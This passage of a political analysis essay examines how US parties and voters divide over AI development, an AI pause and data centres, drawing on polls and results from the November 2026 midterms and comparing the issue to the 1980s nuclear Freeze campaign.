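Individual politicians' positions vary just as much. Sanders wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence. The Republican senator Josh Hawley put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, Understanding AI reported. He and Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, proposed a law to track jobs lost to AI. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have also proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor,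 proposed a state "bill of rights" on AI in December 2025 and opposed federal attempts to block such laws. The proposals from Hawley, Warner and DeSantis would let companies keep training new models.

Outside Congress, agreement across party lines has gone further. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who served under Obama and Biden, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

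### Signs of sorting

Sorting means that people's positions on an issue come to match their party's. Politicians often take a position first, and voters follow. On AI, the strongest cue to voters is Trump's refusal to slow development. It gives loyal Republicans a reason to oppose a pause and Democrats a reason to support one, even if they have thought little about the technology.

The pause campaigns also give partisan cues. Irreplaceable's partners for the October walkout are mostly progressive groups, including Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the federal immigration agency, and none is a well-known conservative organisation. The two senators quoted on the walkout page are Sanders and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. A Republican who fears superintelligence might reasonably feel out of place there. According to Understanding AI, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who shares that fear, described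 the mood of the London march in February as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

Some conservatives dismiss the protests entirely. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), an article on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection, put "protests" in quotation marks when describing September's events in San Francisco and elsewhere. This dismissal resembles Reagan's claim that others were manipulating the Freeze, but does not involve the Soviet Union. However, a blog has far less influence than a president, and Trump had not made opposition to these marches a test of loyalty.

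The issue is not simply a left-wing cause either. In a March 2026 North Carolina primary, a political action committee led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate, supported Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee narrowly won.

### The midterms of November 2026

Candidates campaigned on data centres much more than on frontier AI. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium and beat him. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom Democrats had attacked for voting for data centre tax breaks. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the Republicans' own Senate campaign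 committee had called the issue an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

Polls differ widely on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters, mainly because they asked different questions. In an NBC News exit poll cited by Nazzaro and Frazin, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and 33 per cent called them a major factor. Far fewer chose AI when pollsters asked for the single most important issue. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent chose AI and data centres, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). People readily agree that an issue mattered when asked about it, so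 the lower figures are the better guide to what decided the election.

Opposition to data centres did correlate with planning to vote Democratic. Talking Points Memo's researchers found in August that 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. Some link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show that data centres changed votes, since people who already disliked Republicans may have turned against data centres because Trump supported them.

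An exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway, much as many Reagan voters had favoured the Freeze. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford told a webinar that there was little partisan difference in the places that voted for restrictions, Mills reports. According to the Cato Institute, 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, so the pattern rests heavily on one state. But Ohio voted for Trump by 11 points in 2024, so these were not all Democratic towns.

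Democrats may now try to make the issue theirs. An exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave them a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But in the AP-NORC poll in September, Labow reports, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI as a whole, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The later poll is weak evidence that voters now trust Democrats more on AI as a whole, because it asked about a narrower subject, in contested areas, for a group that wanted Democrats to talk about it.

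### When both parties are split

Both parties are divided over AI. Trump wants fast development, while about half of Republican voters think it is already too fast. Among Democrats, Sanders wants to stop data centres, but Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told the same webinar that a national ban was not a good idea because some places want the investment.

A split like this helps a campaign that wants to block something, because the campaign needs only enough members of each party to object. They can have different reasons, as they did in the 99 to 1 vote. The split also protects supporters from Cohen's effect, because they have no party line to follow. Dan Bonello, who organised against the Howell Township data centre, said "It's not political" and described a crowd of goths and grandmothers with walkers.

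The same split can hurt a campaign that wants a new law. Party leaders prefer issues that unite their own side and embarrass the other, so they tend not to spend agenda time on one that divides their own members. The Freeze got its House vote because Democratic leaders saw something to gain from it. Voters who trust neither party on AI also have no obvious way to reward the one that acts.

The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could give a pause bill hearings and perhaps a vote. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. A treaty with China would also need two-thirds of the Senate. Sanders and Casar can draw attention to a bill, but to pass one they would need a Republican to champion it, as Hatfield championed the Freeze, and enough colleagues to follow him.
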